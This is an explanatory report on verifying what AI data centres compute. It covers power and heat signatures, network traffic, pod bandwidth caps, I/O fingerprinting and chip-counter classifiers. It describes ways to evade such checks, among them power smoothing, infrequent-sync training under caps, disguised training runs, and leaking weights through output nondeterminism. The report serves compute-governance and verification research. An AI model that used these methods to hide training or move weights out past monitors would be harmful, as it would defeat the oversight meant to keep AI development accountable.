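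Scientific simulation is harder to tell apart from AI training. *Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads* (Govind, Bhalachandra and colleagues, 2023) found that on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory, simulations typically drew more power on average than machine learning. Machine learning's power use fluctuated periodically at the end of each epoch, a full pass through the training data. At another national computing centre, *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* found that machine learning drew enough power to push GPU nodes to their temperature limits. Which kind of work uses more power seems to depend on the programs and the machine. Many simulations alternate between computing and exchanging data, so their power use may also fluctuate regularly.

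Mining should draw nearly constant power, because no chip has to wait for the others. Changes in load come from outside the computation, such as when the owner shuts down because electricity has become expensive. ESIG notes that mines can ramp up or down within seconds.

Power readings can distinguish between programs that an analyst already knows. *Recognizing HPC Workloads* describes a classifier that recognised standard benchmark programs from external power measurements alone. It is harder to identify a program that the analyst has never seen and whose operator wants to hide it.

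### Ten readings a second, by workload

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) contains some of the most detailed public data on AI power use. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues ran standard AI benchmarks at a US national laboratory on servers that each had four H100 GPUs and two ordinary processors, and recorded the power draw of these components every 0.1 seconds.

| Workload | Power per node | Pattern |
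|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.42 kW | Flat |
| Training Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 16 nodes | 0.75 to 3.0 kW | Large swings, mostly during evaluation |
| Llama-3 70B inference, all prompts sent at once | Up to about 2.8 kW | Quick rise, then steady or falling |
| Llama-3 70B inference, prompts sent over time | Up to about 2.9 kW | Levels off as requests increase |
| Rated maximum | 3.52 kW | |

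Fine-tuning Llama-2 70B on 2 to 16 nodes began with about three minutes of loading data and setting up. Power then fluctuated rapidly, with periods of low activity in between. Both the average power and the size of the fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of nodes. This is consistent with the chips working in step, since independent fluctuations would have grown only with the square root of the number of nodes.

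The largest power swings in the table came from evaluating Stable Diffusion during training, not from exchanging gradients. The cluster stopped training now and then to generate images, and the power draw of the 16 nodes then moved between roughly 12 and 48 kW. Generating images is inference, so a training job can contain stretches of inference, and a verifier who classified only a few minutes of the job might get the wrong answer.

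With a steady stream of requests, an inference node's power levelled off near 2.8 kW at 25 prompts a second, apart from some sudden drops. More requests made users wait longer but hardly raised the power. A heavily used inference server can therefore draw about as much power as a busy training server, and quite steadily.

Vercellino and colleagues then used the measurements to simulate a year at two data centres in one-minute steps. One was a 10 MW site running a mix of training and fine-tuning jobs, and the other was a 1 MW inference site serving coding and chat requests. The training site peaked at 7.3 MW, or 2.6 kW for each of its 2,840 nodes. The inference site peaked at 0.80 MW, or 2.8 kW for each of its 284 nodes, so peak power per node was slightly higher for inference.

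The load also varied by similar amounts at the two sites. When jobs occupied 40 percent of the nodes on average, the ratio of peak to average power was 2.06 for training and 2.04 for inference. At 60 percent, the ratios were 1.54 and 1.52. Both sites had a daily cycle because people submitted training jobs and chat requests mainly during the day and evening. These results depend on the assumed mix of jobs, none of which used more than 16 nodes. A single training run that filled a site for weeks would not follow the working day, but neither would an inference site that was always full. In the simulation, the daily cycle faded as the sites filled up.

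An earlier experiment shows even more plainly how little average power reveals about a workload. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured the power draw of a server with eight H100s once a minute. The median was 7.92 kW while training a language model and 7.97 kW while running a stress test that only multiplies matrices. Training an image classifier took 4.68 kW with small batches and 6.26 kW with large ones. Changing the batch size thus shifted the power draw by about 1.6 kW, far more than the 0.05 kW difference between training the language model and running the stress test.

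### Meters from the chip to the grid connection

Li and colleagues report a peak-to-average power ratio near 1 for data centres running long training jobs, compared with 1.5 to 2.0 for conventional ones. The ratio is probably near 1 because the meter is too slow to record the repeated 80 percent drops in an H100's power. A chip that draws 700 W for 80 percent of each step and 100 W for the rest averages 580 W, so a fast meter gives a ratio of 1.2. A meter that averages over a minute reads a steady 580 W and gives a ratio of 1.

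Meters already exist at many points between the chip and the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the meters at a 150 MW Meta site with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The cluster can do either training or inference. The table combines this account with what Choukse and colleagues say about Nvidia's chip sensors and grid operators.

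| Meter | What it covers | Typical readings |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sensor | One GPU | Every 0.1 s; down to 0.001 s with less reliable counters |
| Rack power supply | 36 GPUs | One-second averages, logged every few seconds |
| Power panel | A few racks, up to 197.5 kW | Every few seconds |
| Main switchboard | Roughly 1,400 GPUs, up to about 3 MW | Every few seconds |
| Grid connection | The whole site | 5 to 15 minutes for planned against actual use |

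Two kinds of averaging take place on the way up this table, and they have very different effects. Averaging over time destroys the rhythm. If a meter averages over W seconds, a smooth cycle with a period of T seconds keeps this fraction of its amplitude:

|sin(πW/T)| / (πW/T).

Averaging power readings over one second keeps 94 percent of the swing in a five-second cycle and 64 percent in a two-second cycle. It removes the swing in a one-second cycle entirely, because each average covers one full cycle. A seven-second average, which Meta uses to decide when to limit power, keeps 22 percent of the swing in a five-second cycle. A 15-minute average keeps at most 0.2 percent of the swing in any of these cycles, reducing 30 MW to 0.05 MW or less. Rock has a similar effect on seismic waves, absorbing the high frequencies first.

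Infrequent logging can also make a power cycle look longer than it is. If a meter stores a reading every three seconds, a five-second cycle appears in the log as a 7.5-second cycle. The log still shows a regular cycle, but anyone who used it to work out the length of a training step would get the wrong answer. Meta's engineers wanted to trigger a countermeasure at each dip in power, but their monitoring was too slow to do it in time.

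Adding together the power draw of many chips obscures a large training run much less than it obscures inference, whose irregular fluctuations partly cancel. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) points out that the power draw of chips in a training run rises and falls together, so distribution units, substations and the grid connection all receive the same step in power. A fast meter at the grid connection could therefore pick out a single job that fills the site quite well, without access to the building. Even in synchronised training, chips differ in timing by some milliseconds, which blurs the finest detail but hardly affects a cycle of a second or more.

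A smaller job running among others is hard to detect in a site's total power reading. At the speed assumed earlier, 5,000 H100s would take less than six days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold above which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would prohibit training. The chips' power draw could swing by at most 3.3 MW, or about 2 percent of the load of a 150 MW site. A sensitive frequency analysis might still find the job if everything else were steady, but meters on racks or panels would show it far more clearly and show where in the building it was running.

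Adding meters also creates more disagreements between readings. When engineers at Meta's site compared the rack power supplies' readings with those from an oscilloscope and the panel sensors, the power supplies consistently overstated the racks' power. The 70th percentile of the rack readings in each minute matched the panel readings best. A verifier who didn't know about such a bias could mistake it for hidden equipment or tampering.

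### Power smoothing

Companies have strong reasons to get rid of the swings, because a load that rises and falls at the wrong frequency can set other parts of the electricity system oscillating. According to Choukse and colleagues, long transmission lines can resonate below 1 Hz, neighbouring generators between 1 and 2.5 Hz, and the shafts of large turbines from about 7 Hz upwards. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations with a driving force of about 200 MW. They caused no serious disruption, but a large training run could produce a stronger driving force. Some grid operators therefore limit how fast a customer's load may change and how much it may vary at certain frequencies.

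The simplest way to steady power draw is to give the chips pointless arithmetic whenever the real work pauses. SemiAnalysis describes an early version that engineers could switch on with the command "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup=1". Choukse and colleagues built a more refined version called Firefly, which monitors each chip's activity every millisecond and fills the gaps with matrix multiplications. Firefly could raise power to the chip's rated maximum and slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it tied up many ordinary processor cores.

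Ardestani and colleagues tested a different design on a cluster the size of a data-centre region. Their program runs all the time and backs off when it detects that the real job needs the arithmetic units. It can draw nearly 800 W per chip, and it slowed applications by less than 3 percent. With the program on, the pulses from training disappeared from the cluster's power record. Users turn it on with a single setting.

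Nvidia has built another method into the GB200, which lets the operator set a minimum power for normal running and limit how fast power rises and falls. Choukse and colleagues measured this on real chips with a simple on-off test program and a floor of 65 percent of the rated maximum. They also simulated it on a record of actual training, where a floor of 90 percent, the highest the chip allows, used 10.5 percent more energy. Power can also briefly exceed the rated maximum by 10 percent, so it can still vary within a band of at least 20 percent. A 100 MW job could therefore still fluctuate by about 20 MW, which a fast meter at the grid connection might well detect.

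Batteries or other storage in the racks avoid the waste. They charge while the chips wait and discharge while the chips compute. Choukse and colleagues simulated this for the same training record and found that the power drawn from the grid was smoother, with lower peaks. *EasyRider* proposes a rack power supply that works in a similar way. When the rack's power falls by 80 percent, the supply spreads the change in grid power over tens of seconds.

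Energy storage in the rack and pointless arithmetic both smooth out the power swings visible from the grid. With storage, the chip's own sensor still records every swing, so a verifier with access to that sensor can still see them all. Pointless arithmetic flattens the power at the chip as well, so a verifier would need other readings, such as memory use or network traffic, which classifiers can combine with power.

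Because power draw can be smoothed, a verifier learns more from seeing dips than from not seeing them. Deep, regular dips across thousands of chips are still fairly strong evidence of training, or at least of some tightly synchronised job. A flat line near full power fits smoothed training, a stress test, mining and a busy inference service about equally well. It also isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because the local grid operator may have required it.

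### Heat as delayed power

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Thermal readings therefore carry the same information as power readings, minus whatever the building and its cooling system blur on the way out. A simple model treats the site as a store of heat with a time constant τ. After a sudden change in power, the heat output completes 63 percent of the change in τ seconds. A power cycle with period T then appears in the heat output with its amplitude reduced by a factor of

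√[1 + (2πτ/T)²].

If τ is 10 minutes (600 seconds) and the power cycles with a period T of 5 seconds, then 2πτ/T is about 754, and the swing in heat is about 754 times smaller than the swing in power. A 30 MW swing in power therefore produces a heat swing of about 0.04 MW, which no realistic thermal camera could detect amid changes in wind and air temperature.

Slower changes in power show up more clearly in the heat output. If a checkpoint cuts power by 30 MW for one minute, the heat output falls by 1 − e^(−60/600), or 9.5 percent, of that amount, which is just under 3 MW. A cycle lasting an hour keeps 69 percent of its amplitude, and a daily cycle keeps more than 99 percent. Heat readings can therefore show when a site started up, roughly how hard it is running and whether its load follows a daily cycle. In simulations by Vercellino and colleagues, these same slow patterns did not separate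 training from inference.

Temperature measured inside the chip follows power much more closely than the heat leaving the roof does, because it avoids the delay added by the building. It also depends on the cooling, the chip's position in the rack and the weather. Meta reported, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that training of its largest Llama 3 model ran 1 to 2 percent faster or slower depending on the time of day, because midday heat affected the chips' speed and voltage. Temperature is useful as a check on a power sensor, since a chip that stays hot while its power reading is low deserves a closer look. On its own, it mostly gives the same information as the power reading, less precisely. At the national computing centre, machine-learning jobs drove GPU nodes to their temperature limits, which shows that the work was intense, but a demanding simulation on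 the same nodes could do the same.

### Thermal images from orbit

Satellites can measure heat without the owner's permission, which makes them attractive for monitoring undeclared sites. The British company SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that heat from rooftop chillers, substations and cooling plants shows when a data centre has gone from construction to operation. It also says that this heat changes with the workload, the demands of the grid and the efficiency of the equipment. SatVu is describing its own product, but the basic claim is physically sound, because a building that releases tens of megawatts of heat is hard to hide from an infrared camera.

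*Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a SatVu image of a 700 MW mine. The image's 3.5-metre resolution is fine enough to show which parts of the site give off heat and how much. The site was already known to be a mine. The image did not distinguish mining from AI work, and it's hard to see how one image could, since 700 MW of chips would heat the same coolers either way.

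Ordinary satellite photographs have a similar limit, since they show the buildings but not the chips inside. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, finds them useful for following construction and for broad estimates of capacity. It also cites the view of two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, that the number of chips, their type and their power use are all hard to determine from such pictures.

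A series of thermal images could show whether a site runs at a constant level or varies with the time of day, provided the satellite passed over often enough and the analyst corrected for the weather. At Meta's site, for instance, cooling equipment used noticeably more power in summer. No published study seems to have identified the type of workload from satellite thermal images, or from chip temperature alone. Better satellite cameras probably would not change this, because the ten-minute time constant means that the rhythm of training is lost before the heat reaches the roof.

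## What network traffic shows about a computing workload

An operator can flatten a cluster's power draw with batteries or unneeded computation, but chips that train one model together still have to exchange data. In ordinary training, each exchange is about as large as the model. During inference, when a model answers users, it receives and sends text, which is tiny by comparison. A verifier who measured only the amount of traffic between groups of chips might be able to tell the two apart. The gap is enormous in the simplest case, but newer training methods send less data and newer serving systems send far more.

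### How engineers spread a model over many chips

The largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, and training one on a single chip would take years, so engineers divide the work among many chips. In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) work out what data the chips send over the network under each of the main ways of dividing the work.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. After each step, the groups average their gradients to keep their weights the same. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers. It passes its results to the next chip during the forward pass and receives gradients from that chip during the backward pass. Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside a layer across chips, which must combine partial results several times per layer.

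The table gives the amounts for a small model of 128 million weights on eight chips.

| Method | Data sent | Size | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients for every weight | 256 MB | Once per training step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Results forward, gradients back | 50 MB each way | Once per batch between neighbouring stages |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results within a layer | 50 MB | Four times per layer, 1.5 to 3 ms apart |

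Large training runs usually combine all three. Engineers keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where the links are fastest, and send the other two kinds of traffic over the network. The traffic comes in bursts at close to full link speed, with pauses while the chips compute. This cycle also makes the chips' power draw rise and fall together.

Inference can also use tensor and pipeline parallelism, but it has no backward pass, so no gradients travel back through the pipeline. Replicas of a served model handle requests from different users and don't need to exchange data.

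### Gradients compared with text

The operation that averages the gradients is an all-reduce. A common version arranges the replicas in a ring. The gradients go round once to be added up and a second time to give every replica the result, so each of p replicas sends

2 × (p − 1)/p × M

bytes, where M is the size of the gradients. With many replicas this is close to 2M.

A model with 70 billion weights and 2-byte gradients produces 140 GB of gradients per training step, so each replica sends about twice that, or 280 GB. If a step takes 10 seconds, that is 28 GB/s. Suppose another replica of the same model serves users at 10,000 tokens a second. At 4 bytes per token, its text amounts to 40 kB/s, which is 1/700,000 of the training replica's traffic.

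Scher and Thiergart did a similar calculation for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained mostly with 128 H100s per replica. They assumed that a central server averages the gradients, so each replica sends them only once. That still takes 131 GB/s in each direction, against at most 85 kB/s for text, a ratio of about 1.5 million.

Avesani and colleagues also recorded the packets in a cluster of seven GPUs while it trained a small model, and identified the gradient exchanges in the recordings. An exchange took 0.17 seconds with two GPUs and 0.34 seconds with seven. The ring formula gives 0.20 and 0.35 seconds for 256 MB of gradients at the links' full speed. Since the formula works this well, a verifier could also use it in reverse to estimate a model's size from the amount of data each replica sends per step. The estimate would be wrong if the operator compressed the gradients.

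Some training software saves memory by storing only a slice of the weights on each chip. The chips fetch the other slices from one another as needed, which raises traffic to about 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism, or 42 GB/s in the 70-billion-weight example.

### Training that exchanges data less often

Replicas can synchronise less often than every step. In DiLoCo, each replica trains alone for many steps, and the replicas then average the changes in their weights. With one exchange every 500 steps, the traffic in the example falls from 28 GB/s to 56 MB/s. That is still 1,400 times the data rate of the served model's text, but an ordinary office network could carry it.

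It is less clear how well this works for large models. In the studies Scher and Thiergart review, a model with 150 million weights did about as well with an exchange every 500 steps as with ordinary training. A model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than with ordinary training when exchanges came every 125 steps, and worse again when they came every 500. Compression can reduce the traffic further, and one method shrank gradients by a factor of 117 without harming fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart think that synchronising 100 times less often could probably be combined with 100-fold compression. By their rough estimate, this would cut traffic by a factor of 10,000, which would bring the example down to 2.8 MB/s.

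In simulations, the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than data parallelism, and one of the paper's real training runs used chips in different locations. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a method in which some exchanges involve only pairs of replicas, using links of 100 and 200 megabits a second. Training went much faster when the chips didn't have to wait for data to arrive. At 100 megabits a second, the 280 GB in the example would take more than six hours to send, so a model of that size would also need compression.

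Rare exchanges are also easy to miss. Sending 280 GB over a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes 5.6 seconds, and with 10-second steps the next exchange would come about 83 minutes later. A verifier who recorded one randomly chosen minute would have about a 1.3 percent chance of catching any part of an exchange. Continuous recording would catch every exchange, unless the operator spread the data out to look like steady background traffic.

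### Serving that moves more data

The figure of 40 kB/s for serving assumes that each replica works alone and that only text enters and leaves. Many services no longer run this way. While a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word of the answer. Operators now often run the reading phase (prefill) and the writing phase (decode) on separate machines, so they have to send the cache from one to the other.

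*ARK* (2026) describes this arrangement as common practice and gives an average transfer of 1.6 GB, whereas an answer of 1,000 tokens is only about 4 kB. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analysed a week of records from one Alibaba service and found that sending the cache typically took slightly longer than computing it. AI agents add to the traffic because, when an agent appends a tool's output to a long conversation, the system often sends the cache for the whole conversation again, even though it has computed only the new part.

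*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports how fast a server with eight H200 chips produces this cache for prompts of about 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Type | Cache produced per server |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Conventional | 59.9 Gb/s |
| Qwen3-235B | Conventional | 33.4 Gb/s |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Hybrid | 8.3 Gb/s |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Hybrid | 4.7 Gb/s |
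| Kimi Linear | Hybrid | 3.9 Gb/s |
| Ring-2.5-1T | Hybrid | 2.6 Gb/s |

In the hybrid models, most layers store a limited amount of data, so the cache grows much more slowly as the prompt gets longer.

These rates overlap with those of training. If a replica in the 70-billion-weight example occupies 128 chips in 16 servers, its 28 GB/s comes to 14 Gb/s per server. A server running prefill for MiniMax-M2.5 would send about four times as much. A verifier who looked only at the amount of traffic between servers could easily mistake the prefill server for one used in training.

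Traffic between buildings is no longer a clear sign of training either. The Moonshot researchers modelled a service with prefill in one data centre and decode in another, and calculated that 32 prefill chips would send an average of 13 Gb/s. That is about 1.6 GB/s, or 29 times what the example training run needs when it synchronises every 500 steps.

Mixture-of-experts models create a further kind of traffic. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, the experts, and every token goes to only a few of them. When the experts are on different chips, each chip sends out its tokens' data and later gets the results back. Avesani and colleagues put the amount sent in each of these two exchanges at

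K × (p − 1)/p × M,

where K is the number of experts per token, p is the number of chips and M is now the size of the token data on one chip. Training doubles the number of exchanges because of the backward pass.

If a model with 60 such layers and 8 experts per token is served on 64 chips, and each token's data is 16 kB, one token causes about 15 MB of traffic on its way through the model. At 10,000 tokens a second, the chips exchange about 150 GB/s, more than five times the gradient traffic of the 70-billion-weight replica. The real figure would be lower if several of a token's experts were on the same chip or the software compressed the data. But even if traffic were a tenth as high, little of the original gap would remain.

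A verifier who knew which machines exchanged data, and when, could probably distinguish ordinary training from ordinary serving. During training, gradient averaging has all replicas send and receive equal amounts of data at about the same time, whatever users are doing. During serving, cache transfers go from prefill machines to decode machines, and their size and timing depend on users' requests. Expert traffic stays within the group of chips that serves one copy of the model.

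### Simulations and mining

Scientific simulations often divide a region of space into blocks and give one block to each chip. After every time step, neighbouring chips exchange the values along their shared boundaries. Suppose each block is a cube with 500 cells along each side, and each cell holds five 8-byte numbers. Each face then holds 10 MB of data, so a chip with neighbours on all six sides sends 60 MB per time step, or 600 MB/s at ten steps a second. Each chip in the 70-billion-weight training example sends about 220 MB/s, so a simulation can generate more traffic than training.

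Simulation traffic may be just as regular as training traffic. In a simulation where chips exchange data with their neighbours, they usually share only a few numbers across the whole machine, such as the length of the next time step, while data-parallel training shares gigabytes. But in a ring all-reduce each chip also sends data only to a neighbour, so a list of which chips communicate would not be enough to tell the two apart. Other simulations use Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies. When the data is spread over many chips, each chip has to send a piece to every other one, which resembles the traffic between experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

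Cryptocurrency mining is much easier to recognise. Each chip guesses independently. It receives a short description of the task and sends a result only when it finds a useful one, so messages of a few hundred bytes every few seconds are typically enough. A cluster that draws full power for days with almost no traffic between its servers is more likely to be mining than training a large model, although many small, separate jobs could look similar.

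### Where a verifier could measure

The answer a verifier gets depends heavily on where the measuring device sits. Avesani and colleagues distinguish three places.

| Place | What crosses it | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a server | Mostly tensor-parallel traffic | Hard, because the links are often proprietary |
| Between servers | Gradients, pipeline results, cache | Often possible with standard packet tools |
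| The cluster's outside connection | Prompts, answers, training data, software | Standard network equipment |

Reading individual messages inside a server takes special hardware, but software can measure how much data the chips exchange. Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on these measurements. It recognised the traffic of training with sliced weights, for models of 7 to 70 billion weights, even when they deliberately manipulated the communication.

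Many clusters connect their servers with a version of Ethernet that lets one machine write directly into another's memory. Its packets have ordinary internet headers, so a recording shows the sender, the receiver, the size and the time. If the operator encrypts the contents, a verifier can no longer check whether a packet holds gradients or cache, but the amounts and timing remain visible and can reveal a good deal. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) finds that encrypted traffic between users and ten language models leaks information through features such as the timing of reply packets.

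A public inference service sends more traffic over the outside connection than a training run does, the reverse of the pattern on internal links. A training run that fits inside one building sends its gradients only over internal links. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a replica of the largest Llama 3.1 model needed only 45 kB/s of text during training. A public service adds about 200 bytes of formatting to each token as it streams an answer, so a replica handling 10,000 tokens a second could send about 2 MB/s. Very little outgoing traffic from a busy cluster is therefore evidence against the claim that it serves the public, but the cluster could be training, mining or processing a company's own documents.

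Network taps copy the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues propose using them to log a random sample of the data sent between racks, servers or possibly single chips. Analysts would compare the sample with what the prover's declared jobs should have produced. This would be a much stronger check than measuring how much data moves, but nobody has yet shown how to use such data to establish that a cluster ran only the declared jobs.

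The prover would also worry that a tap might contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides have examined, physical scans of the finished devices, and strict limits on what the taps can transmit. The analysis would run on a small cluster that both sides guard.

### Capping bandwidth between groups of chips

A verifier could also limit network traffic so tightly that large training runs become impractical, without having to recognise them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Manufacturers could build chips into fixed groups, or pods, with severely restricted connections outside the group, or regulators could set an adjustable limit on the number of chips connected in a cluster or the speed of their connections.

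Scher and Thiergart worked out a version for existing chips. Each pod would have 128 H100s with full-speed links among them, but only 1 megabit a second (125 kB/s) in each direction to anything outside. They chose this limit because it is more than the 85 kB/s of text that a pod might need for inference, but only about a hundredth of the 13.1 MB/s they estimated for low-communication training of the largest Llama 3.1 model. Inspectors and cameras would check the network equipment, and a metal enclosure around each pod could block hidden radio links. The proposal requires no access to code, weights or data, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could have it ready in under two years.

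They also considered an operator who places successive layers of one huge model in 128 different pods. Each pod would have to pass on a long list of numbers for every token. Under the cap, the whole chain would process 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, compared with 2.6 million for Meta's training run.

The cap leaves less margin against data parallelism. In the 70-billion-weight example, synchronising every 500 steps takes 56 MB/s, which is 448 times the cap. If 100-fold compression also worked, training would need only 0.56 MB/s, and the cap would slow it only about 4.5 times. Nobody seems to have shown that this combination works for a model of that size, but if somebody did, the cap would have to be lowered. Even without any outside link, a single pod running at the speed assumed earlier would reach one proposed agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and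 a half months.

The cap also slows permitted work. Loading the largest Llama 3.1 model into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a short period of full-speed transfer, for instance every 48 hours. An operator could use that period to synchronise replicas. If each training step took 10 seconds, the replicas would run about 17,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the studies Scher and Thiergart cite.

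Text services could mostly adapt to the cap. *ARK* mentions a standard setup for serving the DeepSeek-V3 model on 96 H100s, with prefill and decode on separate machines, which would fit inside one pod. The operator would have to add the formatting for streamed answers outside the pod, because sending it from inside would exceed the cap. The cap might make it impossible to generate images and video or to send cache between data centres. It would also do little to limit training that consists mainly of generating text, as some reinforcement learning does.

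### Recording everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a design that would record all traffic at a data centre's outside connection. The design is meant to prevent a prover from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of the building.

The device computes a hash of the data that passes through it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can recover the data from it. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the full data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks the result. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

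The device would normally sit just after the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. If the traffic stays encrypted further inside, the device hashes it in encrypted form, and the prover has to keep the keys. Optical splitters give each side a copy of what the device sends, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

A prover could still try to hide messages in packet headers or timing, so the device replaces freely chosen header values with random numbers that both sides generate together, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Storage seems affordable. A year of full records for 100,000 chips that stream 200 million tokens a second would fill about 1,260 petabytes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the disks would cost €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre.

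The largest remaining leak is through the answers. Repeating a computation on AI chips doesn't always give exactly the same result, so the check has to allow small differences, and a prover could use them to hide about 0.1 bits of information per token. A fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could send out 40 megabits a second this way, enough to copy out the 140 GB of weights in the 70-billion-weight example in about eight hours. Software that gives identical results every time could prevent most of this leakage.

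The device would not detect a secret training run in progress, because the gradients never reach the outside connection. If the prover then used the secret model to answer requests from inside the building, a random check could expose it, since the declared model would give different answers. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device yet, and it would work only if inspectors could make sure the building had no other connection.

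## Classifiers trained on chip readings and how well they do

Some kinds of computing look alike when measured by power, heat or network traffic alone. A workload classifier combines many readings and learns from labelled jobs how the kinds differ. In June 2026 Rahman and Tajdari presented a classifier that distinguished training from all other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, using only readings that Nvidia's chips already provide. However, their jobs ran on at most eight chips, and a later study found that similar classifiers can fail badly on programs they were not trained on.

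### From readings to a score

Rahman and Tajdari read nine standard counters once a second. The counters cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out over the link to the rest of the server. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the job, and it doesn't reveal the model's weights or training data.

Software then cuts the record into overlapping windows. For the main results each window lasted 30 seconds and the next one began 15 seconds later. The software turned every window into 166 numbers, called features. Of these, 117 are plain statistics, 13 for each counter, such as the average, the spread and the maximum. Others describe change over time. The autocorrelation, for example, measures how well a reading matches itself k seconds later:

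r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²,

where x_t is the reading at second t and x̄ is its average over the window. If power jumps between 300 and 700 watts every second, r₁ is close to −1 and r₂ close to 1. If it only jitters at random, both are close to 0.

The features go into a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether memory use rose during the window, and produces an estimated probability that the job is training. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the labelled windows, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The forest's score is the average of their estimates. If 300 trees give a window a probability of 1 and 100 give it a probability of 0, the score is 0.75. The monitor's operator chooses the score that triggers a flag.

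To measure accuracy, Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They kept all the windows from each run in the same part. It is unclear whether Kong and colleagues took that precaution with their earthquake records.

### Why arithmetic intensity is not enough

A verifier might hope for a simpler rule, based on one property of the computation. An obvious candidate is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from its memory:

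I = operations / bytes moved.

It determines whether arithmetic or memory holds a program back, because

fastest possible speed = min(peak speed, I × memory bandwidth).

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and move about 3.3 terabytes a second to or from memory, which is roughly 300 operations per byte. A program that performs fewer operations per byte spends part of its time waiting for memory.

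A language model performs about two operations per weight for every token, a multiplication and an addition. If each weight is 2 bytes and the chip handles B tokens together, it performs 2B operations for every 2 bytes of weights, so I is about B, ignoring the other data the chip moves. Writing the next token for 32 users at once gives an intensity of about 32. Reading a 2,000-token prompt gives about 2,000, and so does the forward pass of a training step on 2,000 tokens. Arithmetic intensity can therefore separate training from writing answers (decode), but not from reading prompts (prefill).

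Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them (35.3 percent) fell within training's range of arithmetic intensity. Prefill matched training almost exactly in one common number format. Image recognition moved into the training range when the chip processed more images at a time. Decode stayed outside it. Rahman and Tajdari chose the configurations as difficult cases, so 35.3 percent is not an estimate for ordinary inference. But busy services process long prompts and large batches all day, and a rule based on intensity alone would repeatedly misclassify them as training.

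### Accuracy on familiar chips

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent datacentre chip.

| Kind of job | Runs |
|---|---|
| Training, undisguised | 446 |
| Training, deliberately disguised | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video processing | 36 |
| Idle chip | 34 |
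| Other | 14 |

The classifier flagged 98.9 percent of the training windows (its recall) and 3.06 percent of the others (its false-positive rate). Of the windows it flagged, 97.4 percent were training. That share is high partly because 62 percent of the runs were training.

The paper presents these as results for undisguised jobs, but they come from 1,396 runs, and only 983 of the 1,404 runs were undisguised. At least 413 of the runs behind the results must therefore have been disguised, and the training data included other examples of the same disguises. When all nine chip models were in the training data, the classifier made no mistakes on new runs of undisguised jobs. An early version, trained only on undisguised jobs, averaged 97.6 percent on programs that Rahman and Tajdari had left out of its training data. That figure is more useful to a verifier who expects unfamiliar software.

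Shortening the window to five seconds left the overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 98.15 percent. A training step often takes a second or more, so five readings a second apart can't show much of a rhythm. The classifier therefore probably relies more on the level and short-term variation of the readings than on the regular rise and fall that makes training so visible on a fast power meter.

Combinations of features also matter. Logistic regression, which adds up the features using a fixed weight for each, got only 89.8 percent right. Unlike a tree, it can't learn that high power means one thing when memory use is steady and another when memory use is climbing.

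Rahman and Tajdari attribute the good results partly to energy, arguing that training requires three times as much arithmetic as inference and that no operator can avoid this. This is true for each token, but a fully loaded chip draws about the same power whether it is training or running inference, and it processes fewer tokens when training. A verifier who doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed therefore can't use energy alone to distinguish a given amount of training from three times as much inference.

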